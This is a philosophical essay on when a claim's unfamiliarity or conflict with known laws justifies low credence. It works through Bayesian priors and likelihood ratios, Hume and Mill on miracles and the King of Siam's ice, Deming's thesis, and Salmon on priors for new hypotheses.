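# Unfamiliar Claims and Claims That Conflict With What Is Known: When Strangeness Justifies Low Credence

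## Credence, prior probability and background knowledge

How far a claim's strangeness is a reason to doubt it is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief. Two claims about machines show why the answer isn't obvious. In 1913 American prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud. While selling stock in a radio company, he had said that it would be possible to send the human voice across the Atlantic before many years. The prosecutors called such statements absurd, in an accusation that Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). The other claim dates from 2001, when the inventor of the EmDrive, a closed metal chamber, said that it would push a spacecraft forward when filled with microwaves, although nothing left the chamber.

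The two claims sound about equally odd to a listener who knows no physics. But in 1913 wireless telegraphs were already sending Morse code across the ocean, no accepted law ruled out sending speech, and radio later did carry it. A working EmDrive would break the law of conservation of momentum, under which an object cannot speed itself up without pushing against something outside it or throwing something out. A listener who goes by oddness alone will treat both claims alike and get at least one of them wrong. To say precisely how much oddness should lower a person's confidence, and whether it matters where the oddness comes from, we need some vocabulary from probability theory.

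### Bayes's rule

Beliefs come in different strengths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is certain of being alive, fairly confident of staying alive until a conference next month, and less confident that their talk there will go well. Philosophers call these strengths credences and write them as numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

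A person's credence in a claim depends on what they already know. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1* (Secular Frontier, 2012) gives the example of a factory worker and his supervisor, who can reasonably have different credences that the worker will get a pay rise because the supervisor has seen the budget. A person's background knowledge is everything they already accept that bears on the claim, including theories, records and known causes. A claim's prior probability, or prior, is its credence on background knowledge alone, before anyone counts the evidence under discussion.

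A prior can rest on reasons rather than a hunch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* lists considerations that can properly inform one, including the simplicity of the hypothesis, whether it is ad hoc, and whether it fits with a reasonable causal mechanism. A doctor also uses the base rate of a disease, which is how common it is among people like the patient. Exact numbers are often unavailable, but this matters less when the evidence is strong, because strong evidence can turn a wide range of priors into a narrow range of posterior probabilities.

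The evidence enters through the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Write H for the claim, E for the evidence and B for background knowledge, and read P(H | B) as "the probability of H given B". Bayes's theorem then states:

P(H | E and B) = P(E | H and B) × P(H | B) / P(E | B)

The awkward term is the last one, the probability of the evidence whether or not the claim is true, which is usually hard to estimate. There is a way around it. Write out the same equation for the denial of H, divide one equation by the other, and the awkward term cancels. What remains is the odds form of Bayes's rule:

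posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so odds of 1 to 4 correspond to a credence of 1/5, or 20%. "Posterior" means "after the evidence".

Suppose a test is always positive when a claim is true and positive one time in a hundred when it is false. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 100. If the claim's prior odds are 1 to 999, a credence of 0.1%, a positive result raises the odds to 100 to 999. That is a credence of 100/1,099, or about 9%, so the claim is still probably false. If the prior odds are 1 to 4, a credence of 20%, the same result raises them to 100 to 4, a credence of about 96%.

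A test might detect every true claim but also come back positive for 1% of false ones. Among 1,000 claims with a prior of 0.1%, the one true claim would test positive, but so would about ten of the 999 false ones, so only one positive in eleven would be genuine. Among 1,000 claims with a prior of 20%, all 200 true claims would test positive, along with just eight of the 800 false ones.

The positive result raised the credence in the improbable claim about ninetyfold. A second positive result would raise the odds to 10,000 to 999, a credence of about 91%, provided the two tests' errors are independent. If one faulty instrument produced both results, the second adds little evidence.

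It is easy to confuse doubts that lower a claim's prior probability with doubts that weaken the likelihood ratio. Arbital's *Extraordinary claims*, an article in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and reasoning, gives the example of a stranger who offers to rent out an apartment in New York and says he owns it. Many people own apartments in New York, so the prior is not especially low. But rental scams are profitable, so he might say he owns the apartment even if he doesn't, and this weakens the likelihood ratio. Better but still ordinary evidence, such as the deed, can address this doubt.

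### What makes a claim extraordinary

The astronomer Carl Sagan made the slogan "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" famous in 1979 and 1980. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi had already printed a near-identical sentence in *On the Extraordinary* (1978), an essay on how to judge reports of the paranormal. In Secular Frontier's Bayesian reading, an extraordinary claim has a very low prior probability, and extraordinary evidence has a likelihood ratio high enough to make up for it. For example, a claim with prior odds of 1 to 999 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 999 before it is more likely true than false.

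To reach a ratio of that size, a surprising claim needs evidence that would hardly ever turn up if the claim were false. Suppose the evidence has a probability of 50% if the claim is true and 1% if it is false. Raising the 50% to 100% only doubles the ratio, but cutting the 1% to one in 100,000 multiplies it by a thousand.

Evidence strong enough to overcome a low prior is more common than the word "extraordinary" suggests. *Strong evidence is common* points out that someone's saying "I can juggle" is very strong evidence that they can. Similarly, the prior that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058 is one in a million, yet anyone who sees that number on the screen rightly believes it at once. Nobody finds 282,058 strange, despite its low prior. A claim can have a low prior or seem strange without doing both.

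Read this way, the slogan follows from probability theory, but it gives no way to identify which claims have low priors. The geologist David Deming has complained that its meaning is wholly subjective, and people on opposite sides of a dispute can each invoke it, as the philosopher David Thorstad did in *Epistemics* (2023) against high estimates of existential risk. A healing that believers credit to the Virgin Mary is a very extraordinary claim on a naturalist's background knowledge and perhaps not extraordinary at all on a Catholic's. Secular Frontier advises both to write down their background knowledge, which will show where they disagree but won't settle the disagreement.

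Truzzi wanted a less personal standard. He argued that people confuse their own astonishment at a thing with how unexpected it is under scientific theory. An adult thirty inches tall, for example, astonishes most people but hardly troubles a biologist. Truzzi was amazed to find that many scientists thought telepathy more believable than the Loch Ness monster. He thought the monster should be more believable, because a large unknown creature in a lake would give zoologists one more species to describe, whereas telepathy would force psychologists to rethink a great deal. Precognition, the direct perception of future events, might upset physicists' ideas of space and time.

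The distinction is good, but the ranking doesn't quite follow from it, because background knowledge includes records as well as theories. A claim can have a low prior even if it conflicts with no theory. The claim that there is a monster in Loch Ness, for example, has a low prior because people have searched the lake for decades without finding one.

On Arbital's account, a claim is extraordinary if it contains precise detail that nothing yet supports or if it violates a deep generalization about causes. Extreme consequences don't make a claim extraordinary, and the number of people who believe it is irrelevant. The example is global warming, judged before looking at any temperature record. Carbon dioxide traps heat, so adding a lot of it should warm the planet. Suppose that summers in the imaginary country of Freedonia have never averaged above 30°C, and that this warming might break the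 pattern. The behaviour of carbon dioxide is a far more exact regularity than Freedonia's weather and comes earlier in the chain of causes, so the Freedonian pattern is the one to give up.

That seems right for this case, though the Freedonian record still counts for something. It would count for more if someone could point to a process that had held the temperature down before, such as plants taking up the extra gas.

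### The absurdity heuristic

In practice, few people work out a prior. They dismiss claims that strike them as absurd. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, calls this the absurdity heuristic: the less something resembles what typically happens, the less probable it seems. The heuristic usually works (most objects don't fall upward, for example), but he describes three circumstances in which it misleads.

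In one of these circumstances, people know the underlying laws, and the laws contradict the surface pattern. Anyone who can calculate how a helium balloon moves should trust the calculation over the feeling that objects fall. De Forest's case falls under this heading. A more general version of the same mistake occurs when the overriding information is abstract but isn't a physical law. Yudkowsky's example is people who cannot accept studies finding no net benefit from additional medical spending, because they take it for granted that medicine cures. The example is contentious, and it works only for someone who already trusts the studies. The remaining circumstance, which matters most for forecasts, is that the surface pattern itself sometimes doesn't last over the period in question. Yudkowsky thinks this is normal when looking fifty years or so into the future.

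He does not conclude that anything can happen. He remarks that, to our knowledge, none of the twentieth-century events that would have seemed absurd in the nineteenth century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. On his account, the surprises conflicted with habit and expectation but not with the deepest known law.

One commenter on the post called this slightly wrong. Nuclear reactions do break the law as physicists understood it in the 1850s. The law survives because physicists now count mass as a form of energy, following Einstein's E = mc². The remark therefore holds for the law in its present form, but someone in 1850 who gave zero credence to any apparent breach would have been overconfident.

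Yudkowsky's boldest claim is that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic did worse than maximum entropy, which means spreading credence evenly over the possible outcomes, or 50% on a yes-or-no question. He writes that people would have done better to say "I don't know".

Another commenter replied that the evidence for this is a selected sample, because Yudkowsky was looking at things that seemed absurd and then happened. Judging the heuristic requires all the predictions that seemed absurd, including the forgotten ones that came to nothing. If people in 1900 scoffed at 1,000 predictions and 20 came true, a historian could list 20 absurd-sounding predictions that came true, even though a credence of 2% in each of the 1,000 would have been well calibrated. Neither side had the actual numbers. The commenter only remembered a list of forecasts from 1900, about half of them accurate,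 but those were forecasts in general, so the list doesn't show how the absurd-sounding ones did.

The objection does not refute all of Yudkowsky's view. A reader of his follow-up post on the blog Overcoming Bias observed that it can be right to bet against each absurd prediction but wrong to bet that none of them will come true. If 100 independent predictions each have a 5% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. The future as a whole will very probably look absurd to us, even though any particular absurd prediction about it is probably false.

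Later commenters distinguished two meanings of "absurd". Calling a claim absurd can mean that it lacks surface plausibility, which may be weak evidence against it and justify a somewhat lower credence. It can also mean that the claim's probability is below 1% or 0.1%. One commenter argued that, for a prediction about the distant future, a lack of surface plausibility can never by itself justify a probability that low.

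Whether calling predictions absurd is less accurate than saying "I don't know" depends on what credence "absurd" expresses and how often such predictions come true. Suppose, as one of the commenters did, that people who call a prediction absurd mean 1%, and that one such prediction in ten comes true. A standard way to score forecasts is to add up the negative natural logarithms of the credences given to what actually happened, so a lower total is better. Over ten predictions, someone who always says 1% scores about 4.7, someone who says 10% scores about 3.3, and someone who says 50%, which amounts to "I don't know", scores 6.9. Saying 1% becomes worse than saying 50% only when more than about 15% of absurd-sounding predictions come true. If "absurd" means 0.1%, its advantage over 50% almost disappears even when one prediction in ten comes true. Yudkowsky's comparison with maximum entropy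 may therefore be correct for people who treat absurdity as near-impossibility. For people who treat it as a reason to lean against a claim, the comparison would be correct only if a startling share of absurd predictions came true.

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a different difficulty in Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi project that included a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether this was the bias Yudkowsky had described. Alexander answered that every argument eventually rests on a judgement of absurdity. If he calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check that against their past projects, but he would then be assuming that they have no secret construction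 technology, and his only argument against such technology is that it would be absurd. He adds that Yudkowsky's three circumstances help mainly when somebody else has already supplied the facts that contradict the intuition. For people thinking alone he suggests, among other things, assigning probabilities to predictions and checking whether the things they rate at 1% happen 1% of the time.

Alexander is right that nobody can argue for every premise, but the premises he stops at rest on more than feeling. His belief that the Saudis have no secret construction technology draws on a good deal of knowledge about how builders work and how hard large secrets are to keep, and he could state much of it if pressed. The sense that a claim is absurd often comes from background knowledge of this kind, and its worth depends on what that knowledge turns out to be when a person spells it out.

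A claim commonly seems strange for one or more of four reasons. It may be merely unfamiliar, outside the hearer's experience but not contradicted by any accepted theory or record. It may conflict with an accepted theory, so that the two cannot both be true or are unlikely to be, as with the EmDrive's claimed thrust and the conservation of momentum. It may lack a known mechanism, meaning that nobody can describe a chain of causes that would produce the claimed effect. Or it may lack a precedent, a past case of the same kind, as sending speech across the Atlantic did in 1913.

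## Contrary to experience or outside it: Hume, Mill and Deming

Philosophers have disagreed for more than three centuries about which claims are merely unfamiliar and which contradict something known, and their usual example is ice.

### The King of Siam and the Indian prince

In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), John Locke tells of a Dutch ambassador who described Holland to the King of Siam, now Thailand. The ambassador said that in cold weather the water there sometimes grew so hard that people walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's earlier strange stories because he took him for a sober and fair man, but that he was now sure the ambassador was lying.

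For Locke, the probability of a claim rests on how well it agrees with our own experience and on how good the testimony for it is. An Englishman who hears that someone walked across a frozen pond can rely on both, but someone born in the tropics has only the testimony. If all his experience has been "quite contrary", even a witness of spotless character will hardly persuade him. Locke is describing how people respond, and he doesn't say whether the king of Siam was right to disbelieve such a report.

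David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that a wise person will hardly ever believe a report of a miracle, because the uniform experience behind a law of nature outweighs the testimony. The king's story is an obvious difficulty for this argument. If our uniform experience of death entitles us to reject a report of a resurrection, the king's uniform experience of liquid water seems to entitle him to reject a report of ice. According to John Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), Hume ignored the difficulty in his first edition and answered it in 1750, in a paragraph about an Indian prince who disbelieved reports of frost. He then sent the printer a further note, which arrived so late that it went on the last page.

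Hume answered that the prince "reasoned justly" in demanding very strong testimony, but that ice was not contrary to his experience, only "not conformable to it". As Hume explains in the note, the inhabitants of Sumatra have always seen water liquid in their own climate, so they should regard the freezing of their own rivers as a prodigy. But they have never seen water in Muscovy (Russia) in winter, so they can't be sure what happens to it there. Analogy would not have led them to expect ice either, because water doesn't thicken by degrees as it cools but goes hard all at once. Hume therefore called ice extraordinary but not miraculous. A dead man's return to life would be a miracle, because nobody has observed one in any age or country.

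The Sumatran case makes the distinction look sound. To a Sumatran who has never seen ice, a frozen river in Sumatra and a frozen river in Muscovy are about equally strange, but only the first contradicts anything they have observed.

### Earman's critique

Earman, a philosopher of science, thinks the distinction can't support Hume's argument. The prince has seen water countless times, always as a liquid, and we know of countless people who died and stayed dead. The two experiences look equally uniform to the people who have them, so it is hard to see why ice is any less contrary to the prince's experience than a resurrection is to ours. Critics have been calling the distinction a sophistry since George Campbell did so in 1762.

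In his note, Hume hints at a way out, which is to count the experience of all mankind and not just the prince's. That would separate ice, which many people have seen, from a resurrection, which nobody has seen. But the prince can learn what Russians have seen only by trusting their testimony, and Hume meant to weigh experience against testimony, so he can't count testimony as part of experience. Pooling everyone's experience would also once have given the wrong answer. If our species arose in the hot climate of Africa, as scientists now think, there was a period when all humans had the prince's experience of water, and a true report of ice would have faced the same objection as a report of a resurrection.

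The note also says that ice does not contradict experience of cases in which "all the circumstances are the same". Earman replies that circumstances are probably never exactly the same twice, so if every difference matters, past experience has no bearing on any new case. If only the relevant differences matter, nobody can say in advance which those are, because finding out is part of the investigation. The prince was in effect assuming that temperature makes no difference to whether water is liquid, a mistake he couldn't have discovered just by thinking about it.

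Perhaps his mistake was to draw a conclusion about temperatures he had never experienced. Earman answers that everyone who learns from experience does something similar. All induction goes from observed places, times or temperatures to unobserved ones.

Earman traces these difficulties to a rule that, as he reads Hume, gives a generalization a probability of 1 when every observed case has fitted it. An exception then has prior odds of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero, so no evidence could make the exception credible. Scientists do not reason this way. In an earlier paper, *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* (1993), Earman pointed out that physicists spend much time and money looking for proton decay, which nobody has ever observed. The search would make no sense if they were certain that protons never decay. Richard Price, who arranged the publication of Bayes's essay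 on probability, had made a similar point against Hume in the 1760s. If a solid object has landed on the same face a million times, it will probably do so again, but this isn't certain (Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of an exception at about one in a million).

So exceptions to laws of nature must get a probability above zero, however low. But ice also had a low, nonzero probability for the prince. The extraordinary and the miraculous then differ in degree, and good enough testimony could in principle establish either.

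Earman adds that the prince must have known of some analogies to water freezing, such as steam condensing as it cools and molten metal hardening. Hume could perhaps reserve certainty for laws whose exceptions would have no analogy at all. Earman finds some appeal in this but doubts that it would rule out religious miracles, because analogies are too easy to find. If hardening metal is an analogy for ice, someone could offer recovery from a catatonic state as an analogy for resurrection.

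### Millican's reply

Peter Millican, a Hume scholar, denies that Hume was so dogmatic. In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* (2025), he reads a Humean "proof" as an argument from extensive experience without exceptions so far. Such proofs vary in strength and can conflict, which is why Hume can speak of weighing "proof against proof". Millican infers that Hume's line between proof and mere probability is less sharp than it first appears. His earlier paper *Earman on Hume on Miracles* (2013) argued that a 1761 letter by Hume refutes the reading on which laws have a probability of 1. Hume says in the letter that proofs come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker. Millican complains that Earman left this sentence out. Earman does quote it a few pages later in his book, and concludes that if Hume meant it, Hume has to give up certainty about laws.

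Setting aside readings that treat a proof as certain, Hume and Mill hold similar views on the distinction between claims contrary to experience and claims outside it. If proofs come in degrees, a claim can be more or less contrary to experience. Millican remarks that the distinction between extraordinary and miraculous events plays no significant role in Hume's argument, which treats a miracle as the extreme case of an unusual event.

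Millican's own criticism is that adding more ordinary deaths to the record does not refute Christians, who agree with Hume that the dead stay dead in the ordinary course of nature. They assert that God intervened in one case, which would change the situation much as a Russian winter does for the prince. In Millican's view, the lack of any good evidence for supernatural intervention anywhere is what justifies disbelief.

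We can restate Hume's distinction in Bayesian terms. Suppose nobody has ever recorded an instance of the thing claimed, and let r be the probability that someone would have recorded one by now if the claim were true. The absence of any recorded instance then has probability 1 − r if the claim is true and, ignoring false reports, probability 1 if it is false. It therefore multiplies the odds on the claim by the likelihood ratio, 1 − r.

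Suppose a Sumatran hears that the rivers of Sumatra freeze every few years. If they did, somebody there would almost certainly have seen it, so r is close to 1 and the record reduces the odds of the claim to almost nothing. For the claim that rivers freeze in Muscovy, r is close to zero, because nobody in Sumatra would have seen it happen, and the record barely changes the odds. An intermediate case is the claim that there is sometimes ice on the highest mountain in Sumatra. If a few people have climbed most of the way up, r might be 0.5, and the record would halve the odds.

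On this reading, "contrary" and "not conformable" are the two ends of a scale, as Earman says they must be, but the scale is still useful. If r is near zero, the prince's experience of warm water gives him no reason to doubt the report of ice, though he may have other reasons to doubt it.

### Mill's grades of disbelief

John Stuart Mill thought that Hume's point was correct but fairly obvious, and that both Hume's admirers and his enemies had made too much of it. In *Of the Grounds of Disbelief*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), Mill asks when we may be fully persuaded that a claim is false, rather than merely not believe it. His answer depends on what the claim would contradict.

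The strongest ground for disbelieving a claim is that it contradicts a law of causation. This happens only if someone says that a cause was present and nothing counteracted it, yet its usual effect did not follow. A stone held up by a hand contradicts no law. Mill applies the same reasoning to miracles. A believer says that a further cause, the will of God, produced a new effect, so the question is how probable it is that this cause existed and acted. Millican makes much the same point about the resurrection.

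Mill says we should totally disbelieve a claim that really contradicts such a law. Earman objects that this brings back the certainty that made Hume's rule useless for science. The objection is only partly fair, because Mill allows that we should give up the law if the evidence against it is so good that a mistake in the experiments behind the law is more likely than a mistake in that evidence. But he adds that only another, better established law could justify this, which seems too strict. Bruce Langtry, in *Hume on Testimony to the Miraculous*, argues that experimental reports can justify scientists in abandoning a well-confirmed theory even if they have no new one to replace it.

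A weaker ground for disbelief is that a claim contradicts a uniformity among kinds, meaning a set of properties that people have always found together without knowing of any causal connection between them. Travellers' tales tend to contradict uniformities of this sort, and Mill's examples include men with tails, flying fish and the ornithorhynchus, or platypus. How strongly to disbelieve such a tale depends on how broad the uniformity is. The rule that fish don't fly is narrow, and it is wise to suspend judgement about an exception until someone has investigated. The general structure of animal bodies is a far broader uniformity, based on a huge number and variety of observations, and Mill thinks it is almost as certain as a causal law. He therefore gives very little credence to the monstrous men in Pliny's natural history.

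Some claims contradict nothing and assert only that a new kind of thing exists. Mill finds these "not in the slightest degree incredible" in themselves. We should reject such a claim only if the witnesses are more likely to be lying or mistaken than the thing is to have escaped notice in that place until now. The chance that it has escaped notice is 1 − r, where r is the chance that people would have found it already. Suppose someone reports an unknown species of deer in Kent. If there is a 99% chance that people would have found it already, the lack of earlier sightings cuts the odds that it exists to a hundredth of what they were. For an unknown beetle in an unexplored forest, the chance of earlier discovery might be 5%, so the odds hardly change.

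Mill classes ice with the flying fish, as a fact that conflicts only with a uniformity among kinds. He thinks the king should have waited for confirmation from independent sources before accepting or rejecting the ambassador's story. This seems better advice than Locke's or Hume's. The king was entitled to doubt the story, but he had no good reason to be sure that the ambassador was lying.

Mill also mentions Jeremy Bentham's division of facts that depart from experience into those disconformable *in toto*, in degree and *in specie*. Mill identifies the last class with Hume's "not conformable" facts, but he doesn't define the three terms. Going by their plain meaning, a stone that hung in the air would depart from experience altogether, a man who lived to 140 would depart from it only in degree, and a flying fish would be new in kind. Mill's own scheme has no separate place for departures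 in degree. It should have one, because we can ask how far beyond the recorded range a claim goes. A claim that a man lived to 140 is more credible than a claim that he lived to 900. The prince could not judge ice in this way. As Hume noticed, water does not harden gradually as it cools, so the prince had no trend to extend.

In the chapter, Mill also answers a popular argument against Hume, made by Campbell and others, that we believe very improbable things on ordinary testimony every day. He says they confused improbability before the fact with improbability after it. The odds against a particular man's dying on a particular day may be ten thousand to one, so a guess at the date would probably be wrong. But we believe a report that he died yesterday, because he had to die on some day and nothing in experience counts against that one.

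Whether we should believe a report also depends on how likely someone was to make the same report falsely. Mill discusses an example from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in which a witness who is right nine times in ten says that ticket 79 was drawn from a box of 1,000. The chance that ticket 79 is drawn and the witness reports it correctly is 9 in 10,000. The chance that another ticket is drawn and he wrongly names 79 is only 1 in 10,000, because his errors are spread over 999 wrong numbers. So the report is 90% likely to be true. Now suppose the box holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness says the white ball was drawn. If he is again wrong one time in ten, every error about a black ball produces a false report of white, so his report is less than 1% likely to be true.

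Mill objects that the same witness would make fewer mistakes in the second case. Someone who misreads one ticket number in ten might confuse black with white only once in a thousand. With that error rate, the report of a white ball is 50% likely to be true.

Millican's repair of Hume's argument uses the same comparison. He proposes that testimony can establish an improbable event only if a false report of that specific event would be less probable than the event. The King of Siam could have asked how likely it was that a man he had always found sober and fair would make up a story about water turning hard.

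### Deming's thesis and the flying machine

The geologist David Deming complained that the slogan about extraordinary claims is wholly subjective. To remedy this, he argues in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016) that a claim is extraordinary only if a massive amount of evidence directly contradicts it. Claims that are merely novel, or that most people reject, are not extraordinary and need no special evidence.

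Deming's best example is the heavier-than-air flying machine. People had seen countless heavy objects fall, but this did not make the flying machine an extraordinary claim, because those objects were things like stones, which have no wings or engines. Deming is right about this, and the value of r explains why. Stones fall the same way whether or not flying machines are possible, so watching ten million of them fall leaves the odds on the flying machine unchanged.

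The thesis also gives a reason to reject some dismissals in science. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid struck North America about 12,900 years ago and caused a sudden cold period, the Younger Dryas. Two critics called this an extraordinary claim that required extraordinary evidence. Deming replies that considering alternative theories is part of science. Comets and asteroids do hit the Earth, so the proposal doesn't contradict general knowledge, and calling it spectacular isn't an argument against it. A better objection would be that an impact of that size should have left traces that geologists have looked for and not found.

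The problem is Deming's standard for direct contradiction. He writes that earlier trials count against a claim only if they were "identical in all respects". Discussing cold fusion, he says that changing even one parameter turns a balance of a thousand to one against the claim into one to nothing in its favour.

By this standard almost nothing is extraordinary. Even Deming's own example, the claim that a rock will stay in the air when someone lets go of it, would not qualify. No earlier trial was identical to letting go of this rock in this field this morning, so if a single witness said that the rock hovered, the evidence would stand at one to nothing in favour. This is an extreme form of Earman's problem about "the same circumstances". The standard is also hard to reconcile with what Deming writes about ice. He says that a man who had spent his life in the tropics would regard solid water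 as an extraordinary claim that broke the laws of nature as he knew them. By Deming's definition the man would be wrong to call it extraordinary, since he has never seen water below freezing point.

A more reasonable standard is to weight earlier trials by the probability, r, that they would have turned out differently if the claim were true. Suppose 100 patients have taken a pill without benefit, and the manufacturer claims that a new version works. If only the colour of the coating has changed, the old pill would very probably have worked too if the new one does. With r at 0.95, the earlier failures cut the odds that the claim is true to a twentieth of what they were. If the new pill has a different active ingredient, r might be 0.1, and the odds fall by only a tenth. Deming would treat both cases alike. Judging r takes background knowledge about which differences matter. We know that wings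 and engines affect how things move through the air, and we have no reason to think that the choice of field affects how rocks fall.

Someone could defend the claim about the hovering rock by saying that rocks hover only in that field and only on that morning. Then no earlier trial counts against the claim, but its prior is much lower because it now contains a precise detail that nothing supports. On Arbital's account, such a detail is enough by itself to make a claim extraordinary.

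Deming also goes wrong by weighing evidence as a count of observations. He takes Hume to mean that if people have seen lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one observations to establish that a piece of lead stayed up. Langtry gives a counterexample. A pack contains 51 queens of hearts and one ace of spades, and a normally reliable witness says that someone drew the ace. If the witness mistakes one card for the other once in 100 times, the odds that it was the ace are 99 to 51, a credence of about 66%. The single report outweighs the 51 queens because the witness would have been so unlikely to report an ace if the card had been a queen.

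Langtry also points out that evidence for a generalization need not consist of observed instances of it. An Indian prince could have had theoretical grounds for thinking that water freezes without having seen ice or heard a reliable report of it. Theory can count against a claim in the same way. Nobody had run identical trials in which a device like the EmDrive failed to move, so by Deming's test it would belong with the flying machine. But the evidence for the conservation of momentum counted against it, even though that evidence came from things quite unlike a metal box full of microwaves, such as collisions, rockets and planets.

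## What prior an unfamiliar claim deserves

Physicists' knowledge of collisions and rockets would have counted against the EmDrive even if everyone had found the device perfectly ordinary. Whether the feeling of strangeness adds anything is a separate question. To answer it, we can treat the feeling itself as a piece of evidence. Write S for the fact that a particular hearer finds a claim strange. Learning S multiplies the odds on the claim by this likelihood ratio:

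P(S | the claim is true) / P(S | the claim is false)

If the hearer reacts this way to false claims more often than to true ones, the ratio is below 1 and her reaction is a reason for doubt. If she reacts this way equally often to both, the ratio is 1 and her reaction should not change her credence.

### When strangeness is evidence

A demonstration in optics shows how the ratio can be 1. The wave theory of light predicts a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small ball. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon remarks that people who know nothing about theories of light would think this very improbable, and would have good inductive grounds, because the shadows they see every day have no such spots. When Salmon showed the spot to an introductory class, one student examined the ball bearing closely because he suspected it had a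 hole through it.

The student's surprise was natural, but it wasn't evidence against the wave theory. Everyday light sources are too broad, and everyday objects too large and uneven, to produce a visible spot, so ordinary shadows are no evidence about the theory, just as falling stones were no evidence about the flying machine. Salmon's other example is the gravitational attraction between two small balls in a laboratory, which Henry Cavendish measured with a delicate balance. Between household objects, the pull is too weak to notice. The ratio is 1 whenever a reaction depends only on the hearer's past experience and that experience would have been the same if the claim were false.

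A strange prediction can help a theory once someone tests it. If the spot is certain under the wave theory and has only a 1% probability if the theory is false, seeing it raises a 10% credence in the theory to about 92%.

A plumber who hears an odd claim about household pipes is in a different position from Salmon's student, because she would probably have come across the effect in twenty years of work if the claim were true. Suppose she finds 60% of false claims about pipes strange, but only 20% of true ones. Finding a claim strange then has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, which should lower her credence from 50% to 25%.

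Even a reaction as informative as the plumber's is a proxy for the background knowledge that produced it. Suppose an engineer hears 200 claims about new machines. A hundred of them break a known law of physics, and one of these is true because the law needs revising. The other hundred break no law, and 20 of them are true. The engineer finds 90% of the law-breaking claims strange and 30% of the others, and within each group she is equally likely to find true and false claims strange. She will find 120 claims strange, of which about 6% are true, and 80 not strange, of which about 18% are true. So her reaction is useful if she knows nothing else about a claim.

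Now suppose she checks a claim that struck her as strange and finds that it breaks no law. Six of the 30 strange claims that break no law are true, as are 14 of the 70 other claims that break no law. Both proportions are 20%, so her reaction should no longer affect her credence. Philosophers say that background knowledge B screens off a reaction S from a claim H when P(H | B and S) = P(H | B). Someone who lowers her credence because a claim breaks a law, and lowers it again because the claim feels absurd, has counted the same evidence twice.

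Screening off is complete only if the hearer has examined everything that produced her reaction. Salmon doubts that experts can do this, because he thinks their judgement of whether a hypothesis is plausible comes from training and experience too rich to spell out. If the engineer still feels uneasy after checking every law she can think of, her unease may reflect failures she has seen and half forgotten, and she can reasonably give it some weight. This reason doesn't apply to a hearer who has no experience of the subject.

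Some reactions to a claim come from things that have no bearing on whether it is true. Salmon complains that the probability axioms alone don't stop a scientist from giving a hypothesis a tiny prior because of a hangover, a lovers' quarrel or dislike of its author's politics. A deeply held picture of the world can do more damage, because the person who holds it takes it for knowledge. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1800, but Hans Christian Oersted didn't discover until 1820 that an electric current moves a compass needle. Scientists had a real but weak reason not to expect the effect, since they knew that a static charge doesn't move a compass needle. The needle also turns at right angles to the wire, which made the effect easy to miss. But Salmon adds that a commitment to Cartesian metaphysics had apparently kept other scientists from trying the experiment.

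### The catch-all hypothesis

If strangeness doesn't fix the prior of a new hypothesis, something else must. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, explains why setting that prior is difficult. A scientist's credences in the rival theories of a phenomenon have to add up to 1. If her credences in the theories she knows about already add up to 1, any theory invented later will have a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise.

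The usual remedy is to reserve some credence for a catch-all hypothesis, that the truth is something nobody has yet thought of. A new theory then takes its prior from this reserve. The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony, whose advice Salmon reports, thought the reserve should be fairly large and the priors of existing theories fairly low, because science is difficult and the theory that eventually succeeded was often one nobody had thought of at the time. He also thought a hypothesis seriously proposed by a serious scientist should never get a prior of practically zero, since several centuries of progress show that such hypotheses sometimes succeed.

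Suppose a water company's iron pipes are corroding unusually fast. Its engineers give a credence of 0.4 to acidic water, 0.2 to stray electric currents, 0.1 to a bad batch of metal and 0.3 to the catch-all. A consultant then suggests that bacteria inside the pipes are producing a corrosive acid. None of the engineers has heard of such a thing. If they judge that this hypothesis deserves a tenth of the catch-all's credence, it starts at 0.03. The catch-all falls to 0.27, and the other three credences stay the same.

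A prior of 0.03 is low but easy to overcome. If the engineers find colonies of bacteria at every corroded spot, and this is 100 times more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, their credence in it rises to about 76%. If they had kept only 0.05 in reserve and given the hypothesis a tenth of that, its prior would have been 0.005, and the same discovery would have raised their credence to only about 33%. If they had kept nothing in reserve, their credence would have stayed at zero.

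### Salmon's criteria

A new hypothesis may deserve a tenth of the catch-all's probability or a thousandth, depending on what kind of hypothesis it is. Salmon treats a prior as an estimate of how often hypotheses of that kind have succeeded, and he sorts the considerations that affect this estimate into formal, material and pragmatic ones.

The formal criteria are logical ones, such as whether the hypothesis is consistent with itself and with accepted laws. The material criteria concern its content, including its simplicity, symmetry and analogy to things already known. Salmon doesn't treat simplicity as a virtue everywhere. He cites the psychologist Michael Motley, who found Freud's theory that every slip of the tongue has a hidden meaning too simple. When Motley's six-year-old daughter asked for help cutting up her "meef", she had probably just run "meat" and "beef" together.

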